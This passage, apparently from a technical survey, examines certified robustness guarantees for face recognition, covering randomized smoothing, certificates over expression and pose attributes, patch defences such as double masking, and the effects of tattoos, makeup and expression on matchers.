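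Certification is also slow. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per ImageNet image on a 2018 graphics card. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of the sampling with a calculation on the network's output probabilities. This cut the computation per image by nearly a factor of ten, and by a factor of up to 494 on small devices such as a Raspberry Pi. A tenfold reduction from 110 seconds would still mean an 11-second wait at a gate.

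Voting takes more computation when the system has to search a gallery, because every noisy copy needs its own search. With 100,000 copies and a gallery of 12.4 million, searching for one traveller takes 1.24 trillion comparisons. Averaging requires far fewer, so it may be preferable for large galleries despite its smaller certificates.

An operator could instead compute certificates only during an audit and use fewer copies for daily decisions. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues' classifier took 0.15 seconds per picture but abstained on 12% of pictures because the vote was too close. It abstained on 4% with 1,000 copies and on 1% with 10,000.

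At a border gate, an abstention would normally count as a rejection and send a genuine traveller to an officer. In a watchlist search, it would produce no alert unless staff reviewed every close vote. Cohen and colleagues warn that an attacker can force abstentions with a change slightly smaller than the certified radius, by bringing the vote close to half. This doesn't help an impersonator, who needs a match, but it can help someone who only needs to avoid one.

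The operator can guard against forced abstentions by certifying a majority of at least 60% instead of a bare majority. With 1,000 copies and a failure probability of 0.1%, the software answers only if at least about 55% of the votes agree. If the true share is at least 60%, it will abstain only about once in 1,000 attempts. In the example with σ = 0.25 and pA = 0.99, requiring 60% reduces the certified radius slightly, from 0.58 to 0.52.

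### Removing the noise before recognition

Networks trained on clean photographs usually perform poorly on noisy ones, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. The alternative is to put a denoiser in front of an existing network. Each noisy copy goes through the denoiser, then the network, and the votes are counted as usual. The certificate remains valid because the theorem applies to any function, including a denoiser followed by a network.

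The strongest denoisers are diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) addresses a remaining weakness of this approach, which is that denoised images differ from those the classifier was trained on. This could matter a good deal for faces, because the denoiser has to fill in details hidden by noise, and a plausible eyelid may not match the person's own. Running a denoiser on every copy also adds computing time.

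Denoising may protect face recognition against some edits to appearance but not others. *StyleAT* (Shapira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) tested DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then cleans it with a diffusion model, without the vote count that would provide a certificate. DiffPure helped against DiffPrivate, an attack that edits features such as age or pose, but it made recognition worse under the paper's own attack, BoundStyle, which makes edits of the same kind.

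Shapira and colleagues found that DiffPrivate also adds a faint pixel pattern to the picture, but they found no clear sign of one with BoundStyle. Denoising can remove this pattern, but it is meant to preserve the content of the picture, including a changed expression. To certify robustness to changes of expression, the noise would have to vary the expression instead of the pixels.

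## Guarantees over expression, pose and other facial attributes

Randomized smoothing can certify robustness to a specific change, such as a shift in brightness, if the software varies that property at random instead of adding noise to every pixel. The software makes many lighter and darker copies of the image, the network classifies each one, and the most common answer becomes the prediction. The resulting certificate covers brightness shifts up to a certain size and no other changes. Researchers have extended this approach to rotations and, using software that generates faces, to smiles.

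### Smoothing over one property of a picture

Suppose the random brightness shifts have a standard deviation of 0.25 and at least 99% of the copies receive the winning answer. The smoothing formula gives a radius of 0.58, as it would for pixel noise, but here the whole picture can become lighter or darker by up to 0.58 without changing the answer. In a face crop with 37,632 colour values, a shift of 0.58 has an ℓ2 norm of about 113, nearly 200 times the radius certified with pixel noise. However, the certificate covers only uniform changes in brightness.

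The proof is simplest when two changes in a row have the same effect as one larger change. For example, brightening an image by 0.1 and then by 0.2 is the same as brightening it by 0.3, provided the software does not clip any pixel at black or white in between. *TSS* (Li, Weber and colleagues, 2021) showed that blurring, changing the contrast and moving the whole picture also have this property.

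Rotating a picture by 10 degrees and then by 5 gives a slightly different result from rotating it by 15, because rotated pixels land between the original pixel positions and the software has to estimate new values. Li and colleagues therefore rotate the picture to many closely spaced angles, 556 in one setting for small pictures. They calculate how much the picture at any angle in between can differ from the nearest of these, and certify each rotated picture against pixel changes of that size. If all the rotated pictures pass, no angle in the range can change the decision.

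The method was tested on 500 ImageNet photographs. The table compares the certified accuracy of the smoothed networks with an ordinary network's accuracy against an attacker who searches for the most harmful amount of change. Without an attack, the ordinary network was right 74.4% of the time.

| Change to the picture | Smoothed network, certified | Ordinary network, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness, up to 40% | 70.0% | 18.4% |
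| Brightness and contrast, up to 40% each | 61.4% | 0.0% |
| Moved by up to 100 pixels | 50.0% | 46.2% |
| Rotated by up to 30 degrees | 30.4% | 37.0% |
| Resized by up to 30% | 26.4% | 49.8% |

The certificates are impressive for brightness and contrast, where an ordinary network fails badly, but less so for rotation and resizing. Under the same resizing attacks, the smoothed network was right only 36.4% of the time, which is worse in practice than the ordinary network, though it came with a proof. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took about 200 to 2,000 seconds.

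Li and colleagues did not test faces. In a face system, the alignment step removes most rotation and resizing before the picture reaches the network. A certificate for rotation and resizing could still be useful against small alignment errors, such as those caused by moving the eyes in Poster's experiments, but it would not cover changes of expression.

### How far a warp can imitate a mouth

A warp moves different parts of a picture by different amounts, so it resembles a change of expression more closely than a rotation does. *DeformRS*, which appeared in the same year as *TSS*, certifies such deformations by randomized smoothing. For a face, the controls might be how far the corners of the mouth rise and how far the chin drops. The software would apply many random combinations of these movements to the probe and count how often it still matched.

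A warp can only rearrange what is already in the photograph. It can bend a closed mouth into a fair imitation of a closed-mouth smile, but it can't add the creases in the cheeks. Opening a real mouth reveals teeth and tongue that aren't in the neutral photograph, while stretching the dark line between the lips produces a dark gap at best. A certificate over warps would therefore be a reasonable approximation for slight movements of a closed mouth, but a poor one for a scream, the expression that eigenfaces handled worst.

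### Turning a smile into a number

A face generator can draw the missing teeth because it has learned from many photographs what open mouths look like. StyleGAN, a widely used generator, turns a list of 512 numbers, called a latent code, into a picture of a face. Nearby codes usually give similar faces. Another method, InterFaceGAN, finds directions in the space of codes that match recognisable attributes, so adding a multiple of the "smile" direction to a code makes the face smile more.

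This also solves the problem with rotation. Moving a code by 0.3 and then by 0.2 along the smile direction gives the same code, and so the same picture, as moving it by 0.5. Smoothing therefore needs no correction for the angles in between, as long as the certified system takes a latent code as input and includes the generator.

*Towards Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition*, by Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2023, at a workshop of the computer vision conference CVPR), used this approach to attack and certify three recognition networks. They allowed changes along five directions and set a limit for each, measured as distance in the space of codes.

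| Attribute | Limit |
|---|---|
| Pose | 0.5 |
| Age | 0.5 |
| Gender | 0.2 |
| Smile | 0.8 |
| Eyeglasses | 0.5 |

The limits were chosen by looking at many generated faces and judging how far each attribute could change before the face seemed to belong to someone else. They cannot be compared directly across attributes, because a change of 0.5 in pose and a change of 0.5 in age share only the generator's scale.

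When several attributes change together, their combined size also has a limit. Each change is divided by its own limit, and the squares of the results must add up to no more than 1:

(pose/0.5)² + (age/0.5)² + (gender/0.2)² + (smile/0.8)² + (glasses/0.5)² ≤ 1

This condition describes an ellipsoid, a ball stretched by different amounts in different directions. If the smile changes by its full limit, no other attribute can change. Changing smile, pose and glasses by half their limits gives a score of 0.75, which is allowed, but changing all five attributes by half their limits gives 1.25, which is too high. The ellipsoid contains only about 16% of the combinations that respect each limit separately.

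### Searching for faces that fool the network

The gallery contained 100,000 generated faces, one for each invented person. Pérez and colleagues altered 5,000 of them within the ellipsoid and checked whether the network still matched each altered face to its original more closely than to any other face in the gallery. This is closed-set identification without a threshold. The test is easy to pass without an attack, because an unaltered probe is identical to its reference.

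The attack worked like the pixel attacks described earlier, except that it adjusted five numbers instead of thousands of pixels. It made ten attempts on each face, each taking ten steps from a different starting point. ArcFace still identified 84.9% of the altered faces. A FaceNet model trained on the CASIA-WebFace collection identified 76.9%, and another trained on VGGFace2 identified 71.0%.

The longer 2022 version of the paper, *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition*, also reports attacks that could change only one attribute. The table shows the share of faces each network still identified.

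| Attributes the attack could change | ArcFace | FaceNet (CASIA-WebFace) | FaceNet (VGGFace2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 100% | 99.3% | 98.7% |
| Smile | 99.9% | 99.2% | 98.6% |
| Pose | 99.4% | 99.1% | 98.4% |
| Age | 98.9% | 95.9% | 93.8% |
| Eyeglasses | 95.6% | 88.7% | 86.2% |
| All five | 84.9% | 76.9% | 71.0% |

Changing the smile alone fooled ArcFace on about five faces out of 5,000. When the attack could change all five attributes, it relied most on eyeglasses. Smile ranked fourth for ArcFace and last for both FaceNets, although the difference between smile and gender for the FaceNets was not statistically significant. This agrees with the tests on real photographs, in which a network trained in the same way as ArcFace recognised every smiling face.

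The combined attack fooled ArcFace on 15.1% of faces. The five single-attribute attacks would have fooled it on only 6.2% in total, even if each had succeeded on different faces. Separate certificates for smiling and for turning the head would therefore not guarantee robustness to doing both at once.

The networks also identified fewer of the attacked faces when the gallery was larger, around 85% with 5,000 people enrolled and around 70% with a million. A larger gallery is more likely to contain someone who resembles the altered face.

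Pérez and colleagues then tried a different attack, which looks for the smallest change that fools the network, even if it exceeds the permitted limits. It succeeded on all 5,000 faces, but the average change was about 2.4 to 3.2 times the permitted size, depending on the network. A change that large may mean the picture no longer shows the same person, in which case the network's new answer would be correct.

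When this attack could alter only the smile, it needed 4.3 times the permitted change on average to fool ArcFace, and the resulting mouths were extremely wide open or oddly clenched. But the attack was not very effective, because when it could alter all five attributes, it found only three changes within the limits that fooled ArcFace, whereas the first attack had found 753. An operator who had run only the second attack would have concluded that ArcFace was almost perfectly robust within those limits.

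### A certificate for five attributes at once

To certify a face, the software draws random changes to the five attributes, generates a picture for each set of changes and asks the recognition network who it shows. Pérez and colleagues combine the theorem from *DeformRS* with one that allows a different noise level for each attribute. The most common answer cannot change for any combination of changes δ that satisfies

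√(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) ≤ ½(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The right side is the earlier smoothing formula without the noise level σ, since the matrix Σ contains the noise levels. If the five attributes vary independently, the left side divides each change by the standard deviation of its noise, squares the results, adds them and takes the square root.

Suppose the noise for each attribute has a standard deviation of half its limit, so 0.4 for smile and 0.25 for pose. If pA is 0.99 and pB is 0.01, the right side is 2.33. The certificate then covers a change of up to 0.93 in smile alone or 0.58 in pose alone, which are above the limits of 0.8 and 0.5. Changing smile by 0.8 and pose by 0.5 together gives √(2² + 2²), or 2.83. This exceeds 2.33, so the certificate doesn't cover the combination, but the ellipsoid excludes it too.

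Each limit is two standard deviations, so the right-hand side must reach 2 to certify the whole ellipsoid at this noise level. This requires about 97.7% of the variants to receive the correct name. With more noise, a smaller majority is enough, but more of the variants will look like other people.

The certificate has the same small chance of error as other forms of smoothing. Pérez and colleagues used 10,000 variants of each face to estimate pA and allowed a 0.1% chance of overstating the result. Because certification is slow, they certified 500 faces instead of 5,000. They plotted the best certificates across several noise levels, so a real system, which would have to use one level, might do worse.

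The first test used the same noise level for all five attributes, which makes the certified region a ball. The average certified radius was 0.67 for ArcFace, 0.58 for the CASIA-WebFace model and 0.53 for the VGGFace2 model. The ball needs a radius of 0.8, the largest of the five limits, to include every change in the ellipsoid. The second test used noise proportional to the limits, so the certified region had the same shape as the ellipsoid.

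### What a missing certificate means

Pérez and colleagues describe the certified accuracy within the limits as "remarkably low". They conclude that "certification demonstrates these models can be fooled by stronger attacks", and that the networks are extremely vulnerable to simple changes of this kind. The certificates don't support this conclusion, because failing to certify a region doesn't prove that an attack exists there.

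The noise can prevent certification. With a standard deviation of half of each limit, which by the published formula was the lowest of the six levels used in the second test, about 55% of the random variants fall outside the ellipsoid. With a standard deviation equal to the limits, 96% fall outside. Many of the variants outside it may look like someone else.

A network might correctly identify every face inside the ellipsoid but misidentify some of the variants outside it. If the right name then receives only 90% of the votes, the certificate at the lower noise level covers only 64% of each limit. The face would count as uncertified over the ellipsoid even though no attack within it can succeed.

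Using the same noise for all five attributes makes this problem worse for gender, whose limit is only 0.2. At a noise level of 0.5, about 69% of the variants exceed that limit, so the smoothing vote depends largely on how the network treats faces that Pérez and colleagues would not accept as the same person.

The certificate also applies to the smoothed system, whereas the attacks targeted the original networks, so a proven attack on one might not work on the other.

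The average certificates don't suggest the extreme vulnerability described. The ellipsoid has the same volume as a ball with a radius of 0.46. When the noise was proportional to the limits, ArcFace's certificates had the volume of a ball with an average radius of 0.56, and the FaceNets' averaged 0.49 and 0.44. However, a few large certificates could have raised these averages while many faces fell just short of full certification.

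Stronger attacks may well exist. In the 2022 version, a single attempt with a single step left ArcFace with 99.2% accuracy, while 20 attempts with 20 steps each reduced it to 83.0%. Increasing both numbers from 10 to 20 lowered accuracy by only about 1.5 percentage points, so the attack may have been near its limit, or it may have needed a better search method. In either case, the evidence that ArcFace is vulnerable comes from the faces that fooled it.

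### Following a line of faces through the network

Another kind of certificate avoids random sampling. The method calculates the recognition network's output at every point on a straight line between two latent codes, such as those for a face with open eyes and the same face with closed eyes.

This is possible because many networks use only piecewise linear operations. A layer of weights turns a straight line into another straight line. The ReLU activation bends the line wherever one of its inputs crosses zero, but the sections between the bends stay straight. After passing through the generator and the recognition network, the line is a chain of straight sections, and software can compute where each one begins and ends.

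In an invented example, a face moves from open eyes at position 0 to closed eyes at position 1. The matcher's score changes in straight segments, from 0.80 at position 0 to 0.60 at 0.3, 0.45 at 0.7 and 0.70 at 1. With a threshold of 0.50, the score falls below the threshold at position 0.57 and rises above it again at 0.76. The match holds on 81% of the line, but a test of only the two end pictures would miss the failure between them.

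Mirman and colleagues used this idea in *GenProve*, which calculates lower and upper bounds on the share of a line where the decision holds. The bounds differ because the software sometimes replaces several sections with a simpler shape that contains them, which saves computation but loses precision. *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* (Yuan, Wang and Su, 2023) describes several weaknesses in how *GenProve* chooses its lines. It needs a picture at each end, so certifying a change of pose requires pictures from before and after the change. The faces in between may also change in unintended ways. For example, a line between two faces looking in different directions might pass through a face of a different gender.

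Yuan and colleagues' own method, GCert, replaces the second picture with a direction that it finds in the generator. It analyses how small movements of the latent code alter the picture, and separates these movements into directions at right angles to each other. For a local change, such as one to the eyes, it removes the part of the direction that would alter the rest of the face.

GCert also retrains the generator so that pictures change gradually along each line. An added penalty keeps intermediate pictures close to the shortest path between the two end pictures. In pixels, that path is a fade from one to the other, which doesn't move the mouth as a real smile does. The generator's ordinary training counteracts the penalty by rewarding realistic faces.

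The calculation through the network can be exact, but the proof also depends on the line containing pictures of the intended change. Yuan and colleagues checked this for rotation, movement, resizing and shearing by sampling pictures along lines between altered images, and all 10,000 checks passed. They did not run an equivalent check for changes such as closing the eyes, because there is no objective measurement for comparison.

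### What GCert certified on faces

Yuan and colleagues tested 100 pairs of photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. The network estimated the probability that both photographs in a pair showed the same person, with 0.5 as the threshold. They used GCert to alter one photograph in each pair and *GenProve*'s method to calculate the bounds.

| Change | Decision holds on at least | Decision holds on at most |
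|---|---|---|
| Direction of the face | 97.6% of the line | 100% of the line |
| Hair colour | 95.0% | 98.1% |
| Size of the nose | 90.3% | 95.2% |
| Eyes opened or closed, or glasses added | 60.3% | 69.7% |

The table does not include a smile or any other movement of the mouth. Yuan and colleagues show a generated face in which only the mouth changes, but this demonstrates the generator and is not a certificate. The closest change to an expression in the table is closing the eyes, and its result is combined with the result for adding glasses. A later experiment on a different network covered more kinds of change and found that local ones, such as closed eyes, caused more trouble than changes to the whole face. There is no separate result for a smile in that experiment either.

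An upper bound below 100% proves that the decision changes somewhere on a line, which a failed attempt at smoothing does not. The figures appear to be averages over the pairs. If so, an upper bound of 69.7% means that changes to the eyes altered the decision for at least 31 of the 100 pairs. The results do not distinguish between lost matches and new false matches, and they count a decision as holding even if it was initially wrong.

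For security, whether the network fails anywhere on the line matters more than the share of the line it gets right. A network that is right on 95% of a line is still vulnerable to an attacker who can find the remaining 5%. The lower bounds are not certified accuracy in the sense used elsewhere, because they don't show how many pairs were safe along their entire line.

GCert also certifies changes along only one line at a time, so separate certificates for closing the eyes and turning the head do not cover doing both. Pérez and colleagues found that such combinations were much more effective against ArcFace than single changes. Smoothing over several attributes covers combinations, but its guarantee holds only with high probability, whereas GCert can give a deterministic guarantee for a much narrower set of changes.

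The exact calculation also limits which networks can be used, because each step must be piecewise linear. An ordinary face matcher rescales its embedding to length one, which is not piecewise linear, so that step would need an approximation. The network in this test had no such step because it produced a probability directly. The CelebA pictures were 64 by 64 pixels, about a third as many pixels as the usual face crop. Yuan and colleagues say that faces of 256 by 256 pixels were too large for existing certification software.

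### Generated faces and real ones

Both methods give guarantees for images that a generator can produce. At a border gate, the probe is a photograph, so the operator would first have to find a latent code that reproduces it. The certificate would then apply only to the reproduction, which will differ from the photograph.

A second certificate could in principle cover the difference between the reproduction and the real photograph. Suppose the reproduction is wrong by five steps out of 255 in every colour value, which might look very accurate. In a 112 by 112 crop, this error has an ℓ2 norm of about 3.8. The pixel certificate in the earlier smoothing example had a radius of 0.58, which is far too small to extend the proof to the real photograph.

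The same difficulty arises with smiles. The certificate assumes that a smiling face has the code of the neutral face plus some amount of the smile direction. The code for a photograph of a real smile may deviate from that line, because the person has also tilted their head, tightened their jaw or smiled more on the left. If none of the five controls corresponds to those movements, the smile is outside the certified set, even if it looks ordinary.

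The five directions leave out the expressions most likely to cause recognition errors. None of them represents disgust, a scream, a squint or puffed-out cheeks. In Peña and colleagues' tests, the oldest network recognised about half of the faces showing disgust. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that GCert cannot certify a change that the generator never saw during training, and suggest training the generator further on a few dozen suitable pictures. That would help only with expressions that someone thought to include.

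The directions are also imprecise. Pérez and colleagues note that changing one attribute can alter others, that the generator sometimes adds visible flaws, and that its training photographs are probably biased towards certain kinds of face. The 2022 version reports particular problems with children, whose faces changed in several ways at once when the software altered their age. A network that fails on a badly generated face might still recognise the real person, and the reverse is also possible.

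The limits also depend on human judgement. Unlike a photograph of a real person screaming, a generated image of a scream has no known identity, so Pérez and colleagues had to judge by eye when a face had become somebody else's. A limit that keeps faces looking familiar will tend to exclude the extreme expressions an attacker would try. With limits half as large, more faces would have counted as certified, with no change to the networks.

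A face simulator with separate controls for the jaw, lips and eyebrows could reduce some of these problems. Ruiz and colleagues, cited by Pérez and colleagues, searched a simulator's settings for faces that recognition networks got wrong, but such a search does not produce a certificate. Pérez and colleagues point out that their theorem also works with sets of directions that do not come from StyleGAN. If a simulator measured mouth opening in millimetres, an operator could set the limit from measurements of real people instead of judging pictures by eye.

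## Guarantees for changes confined to part of the face

Describing a pair of glasses, a sticker or a tattoo does not require a face generator. Each can change the pixels it covers by any amount but leaves the rest of the face unchanged. A certificate for such changes applies up to a maximum area, rather than up to a maximum magnitude like an ℓ2 certificate.

### Limited area and limited magnitude

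A square sticker 16 pixels wide covers 2% of a face crop of 112 by 112 pixels. If it turns every value it covers from black to white, the change has an ℓ2 norm of about 28, roughly 200 times the usual certified radius. A faint pattern spread over the whole crop can have a tiny ℓ2 norm and still fall outside a certificate for stickers, so neither guarantee implies the other.

In 2016, Sharif and colleagues computed coloured patterns that fooled a face recognition network and printed them on eyeglass frames. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, reran the attack on digital photographs of ten people, with frames covering 6.5% of the pixels. Randomized smoothing left accuracy below 20% even against fairly weak versions of the attack. Adversarial training against faint changes to the whole picture did better, but its accuracy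 fell below 40% against strong versions.

These failures don't contradict the smoothing certificates. *Adversarial Image Translation* (2019) reports that computed glasses changed face images by far more than the certified radius. It notes that this doesn't break the defence, because the defence addresses a different threat.

Training on patches works much better. In *Generative Dynamic Patch Attack* (2021), the eyeglass attack reduced an ordinary network's accuracy from 98.9% to zero, while the best of three networks trained against patches was still 94.9% accurate. The test used only one attack and an old network. *On adversarial patches* (2019) reports that computed patterns on glasses or the forehead also fooled an ArcFace network, in digital images and in front of a camera.

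### Hiding a patch without knowing where it is

An operator who knew where the patch was could black out that part of the picture, making the patch's pattern irrelevant. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) introduces double masking, a way to do this when the location is unknown.

The operator decides on the largest patch to guard against, then places square masks across the picture at equal steps. To make sure that at least one mask hides the whole patch, wherever it is, the masks must be wide enough:

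mask width = patch width + step − 1

For a patch 16 pixels wide in a 112-pixel crop, using six mask positions in each direction requires masks 32 pixels wide, moved in steps of 17 pixels. Each of the 36 masks hides about 8% of the crop.

The network classifies the picture under each of the 36 masks. If all the answers agree, the system returns that answer. Otherwise, it takes each mask whose answer differs from the majority and adds every mask in the set to it, one at a time, as a second mask. If the answer stays the same under every second mask, the system returns it. If no minority answer passes this test, the system returns the majority answer.

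To certify a picture, the operator takes the version without a patch and checks that the network gives the correct answer under every pair of masks. If it does, no patch of the stated size can make the system return a wrong answer, for the following reasons:

- At least one mask hides the patch completely. The masked picture is then identical to the masked original, so the network answers correctly, and the 36 answers cannot all agree on a wrong one.
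- A wrong minority answer fails the test with second masks, because one of those masks hides the patch and brings back the correct answer.
- If the majority is wrong, the mask that hides the patch gives a correct minority answer. Adding a second mask never changes it, so the system returns it.

The 36 masks form 36 × 35 / 2 = 630 different pairs. Pairing each mask with itself adds the 36 single masks, so certification takes 666 network passes. The method uses no random sampling, so its certificate, unlike one from randomized smoothing, has no failure probability. Daily use takes less computation than certification because, for an ordinary picture, the network usually makes the same prediction under every mask. Xiang and colleagues measured 0.67 seconds per ImageNet picture.

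The check needs the original picture and its correct answer, so it suits an audit on labelled photographs. A border officer cannot use it to determine whether a photograph just taken is safe, because that photograph may already contain a patch. *MRCert* (2026) proposes a method for certifying pictures that attackers have already patched.

### From categories to a match

No one seems to have published a certified patch defence tested on face recognition. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024) lists several certified defences, but they come from image classification. *Robust Face Verification via Disentangled Representations* (2020) trains face verification against patches, which gives no guarantee.

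What follows is therefore an inference from the proof. Double masking works with any program that sorts pictures into categories, including a verification system with a fixed reference and threshold. The operator masks the probe in all 666 ways and compares each version with the reference:

no patch can cause dodging if the lowest of the 666 scores is above the threshold

no patch can cause impersonation if the highest of the 666 scores is below the threshold

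In an invented example, the threshold is 0.30. One genuine pair scores 0.70 without masks and at least 0.36 with them, so it is certified. Another scores 0.62 without masks but only 0.24 when two masks hide both eyes, so it is not certified. An impostor pair scores 0.08 without masks and never more than 0.21 with them, so it is certified against impersonation.

Suppose the person in the first pair puts on a computed sticker, and 35 of the 36 masked probes fail to match. The remaining mask hides the sticker, and the probe with that mask still matches when the system adds any second mask. The system therefore accepts the person despite the 35 failures.

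A simpler rule is enough when only one kind of error matters. A gate could accept a traveller only if all 36 singly masked probes match. At least one mask hides an impostor's sticker, so the gate rejects the impostor as long as their face without the sticker would not match under any of the 36 masks. A watchlist camera could raise an alert if any of the 36 probes matches. Neither rule needs a second mask, but the gate would turn away more genuine travellers and the camera would raise more false alerts.

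### When the mask hides what matters

Double masking assumes that the network can still recognise a picture with two parts blacked out. This assumption is reasonable for a photograph of a dog, but it can fail badly when the answer depends on a small detail.

Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, tested the method on German traffic signs with a patch covering 2.4% of the picture. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 99.2% of the signs correctly, but only 4.8% could be certified. In a smaller network, the error rate was about 3% with a single mask near the border and 50% to 59% with any one of the four central masks. None of the 651 speed-limit signs could be certified, because 30, 50 and 80 signs look the same with the digits hidden.

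Saxena and colleagues then trained the ResNet-50 on signs covered by pairs of the defence's masks, with extra emphasis on the centre. Certified accuracy rose to 60.0%, but the defended system's accuracy on clean signs fell from 96.1% to 93.7%. The proof still holds because it does not depend on how the network was trained.

The features that identify a face are spread more widely than those that identify a speed-limit sign, but a mask 32 pixels wide can still hide an eye and its eyebrow, and two can hide both eyes. FaceIt, the older commercial system, failed to recognize most people in sunglasses. Training on masked faces would probably help a modern network to go on matching photos of the same person. It can help less with telling apart two sisters who differ mainly around the eyes, because no network can use a difference that the masks have hidden.

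Glasses make this problem worse because of their shape. A rectangular mask has to span the full width and height of a patch, as Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) note in *CertMask*. A frame may cover only 6.5% of the pixels, but the smallest rectangle around it could measure 90 by 30 pixels, more than a fifth of the crop, and would contain both eyes. The proof allows masks shaped like the frame, which would leave the eyes visible, but the certificate would then cover only frames that fit completely under one of those masks.

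If the glasses can sit in only one place, the operator doesn't need double masking. Blacking out that region in every probe guarantees that nothing worn there affects the decision, but the system then has to recognise everyone with their eyes hidden.

### The best certificates for classifiers

*PatchDEMUX* (2025) describes PatchCleanser as the best certified patch defence for classifiers that give each picture one label. *CertMask* has since reported higher figures. The table gives both methods' certified accuracy on ImageNet for a square patch placed anywhere in the picture, with both using the same kind of network.

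| Share of the picture covered | Xiang and colleagues | Lyu and colleagues, as claimed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 66.4% | 77.6% |
| 2% | 62.1% | 75.5% |
| 3% | 59.0% | 74.0% |

The higher figures should be treated with caution. *CertMask* uses a single round of masks, arranged so that exactly six of them hide any given patch. If the network's answers for the masked pictures disagree, the system returns an answer that has exactly six votes, or the majority answer if there is none. Lyu and colleagues prove that their arrangement hides the patch often enough, but not that this vote always returns the correct answer. Suppose a patch fools the network in all but one of the pictures where it remains visible. The correct answer then has seven votes, so the system returns the majority answer, which is wrong.

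PatchCleanser's certified accuracy falls to 46.1% for a patch covering 8% of the picture and 20.5% for one covering a quarter. Certified accuracy also depends on the patch's shape. In a test on 500 pictures, the method certified 68.2% against a square patch covering 1% of the picture, but 49.8% against every possible rectangle of that area.

Two separate patches, such as a sticker on each cheek, are even harder to certify against. Xiang and colleagues certified 45.8% of pictures against two patches of 1% each, compared with 63.2% against a single patch of 2%. Hiding two patches takes two masks, so certification requires checking combinations of up to four masks. With 36 masks to choose from, there are 66,711 combinations, compared with 666 for a single patch.

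Certified detection offers a weaker guarantee that is easier to obtain. A patch will either leave the answer correct or set off an alarm. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports certified accuracy of up to 73.6% on ImageNet for a patch covering 2% of the image. Like an abstention in randomized smoothing, an alarm is easier to handle at a staffed gate than at an unattended camera.

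### Tattoos and face paint

For *Impact of Facial Tattoos and Paintings on Face Recognition Systems*, Ibsen, Rathgeb and colleagues (2021) collected 500 pairs of online photographs, each pair showing the same person with and without facial tattoos or paint. They tested ArcFace and a commercial system at thresholds that accepted 0.1% of impostor pairs. Missed matches in the table are a share of the pairs that the system could process.

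| Share of the face covered | Unusable photographs, ArcFace | Missed matches, ArcFace | Unusable photographs, commercial | Missed matches, commercial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than a third | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One to two thirds | 2.5% | 1.6% | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| More than two thirds | 20.4% | 13.2% | 10.9% | 10.0% |

For the most heavily covered faces, the two kinds of failure together stopped ArcFace from recognising 30.9% of people and the commercial system from recognising 19.8%. Many of the failures happened before matching, when the software could not find the face or drew the box around it in the wrong place. A certificate for the matcher would not cover these failures.

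The groups are small. ArcFace's 13.2% represents 15 missed matches out of 114. Its perfect score on small tattoos comes from 155 comparisons, so its true failure rate could still be as high as about 2%. The photographs also varied in quality, and the impostor pairs came from separate collections photographed under controlled conditions.

Both systems still coped with ordinary designs over a much larger area than any patch certificate covers well. But the people in these photographs had chosen their tattoos and paint for decoration or festivals, and a certificate also has to cover patterns computed to defeat the network.

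### Expressions and full-face makeup

An exaggerated expression such as a scream changes a large part of the face. If the changes span 80 by 90 pixels of the 112-pixel crop and there are six mask positions in each direction, the rule for mask width gives masks of 85 by 93 pixels. Two of them at opposite corners would leave only 8% of the crop visible, most of it probably hair and background. A network could not recognise anyone from that, so no genuine pair would receive a certificate.

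A wink might fit under a smaller mask if the cheek and eyebrow hardly moved. Even then, the certificate would hold only if the wink did not disturb the alignment. The same condition applies to stickers.

Neither kind of guarantee covers full-face makeup. If foundation covers 6,000 pixels and changes each colour value by 10 steps out of 255, the change has an ℓ2 norm of about 5, which is far too large for the usual ℓ2 certificates. The makeup also covers too much of the face for a patch certificate. The same applies to makeup designed to fool a network if it extends across the face. Lipstick alone covers a small enough area for a patch certificate, which would hold for any colour or pattern on the lips.

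A certificate can also cover changes limited in both area and magnitude, which might suit light makeup on the lips or cheeks. *Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation* (Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) divides a picture into blocks and allows an attacker to change a fixed number of them, each by a limited amount measured in the ℓ2 norm. To make the calculation manageable, the method checks a larger but mathematically simpler set of changes that includes all of these. It verified 91% of the test pictures on one network, compared with at most 70% for earlier methods. The pictures were of single digits and the networks were small, so the method may be far from able to handle a face recognition network.

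## From a certified matcher to a guaranteed identity check

The certificates described so far protect a matcher's decision about an image, but a bank or border agency needs to know whether the person in front of the camera is who they claim to be. A much larger certified radius would not be enough, because the certified region could then include other people's faces, and an attacker could still target parts of the check that the proof doesn't cover.

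### When tolerance lets in a stranger

If the certified region around a woman's neutral photograph contains a picture of her screaming and a picture of somebody else, the system has to accept both or reject both.

An experiment with 25 men gives a rough idea of how often this would happen. Adini, Moses and Ullman (1997), in *Face Recognition*, lined up each man's eyes and nose with fixed reference lines before taking the picture, so alignment software could not affect the results. They compared the pictures by brightness. A man counted as missed if two pictures of him under different conditions differed more than a picture of him and a picture of some other man under the same conditions.

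| Difference between the two pictures | Men missed |
|---|---|
| Smile | 0% |
| Eyes closed and mouth open | 60% |
| Head turned by 34 degrees | 100% |
| Light moved from left to right | 100% |

Every man's smiling picture was closer to his neutral one than any other man's picture was. For 15 of the 25 men, however, another man's picture was closer to the neutral one than their own picture with the eyes closed and the mouth open. For those 15 men, a region large enough by this measure to include their own change of expression would also have included another man, and a certificate over that region would have guaranteed a false match. A region large enough to include the change of lighting would have included all 24 other men.

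The experiment used simple brightness differences rather than the ℓ2 norm, so the share for an open mouth might differ somewhat under that norm. It also involved only 25 people. In a gallery of millions, some strangers' photos would probably be closer to a person's photo than another photo of that person smiling.

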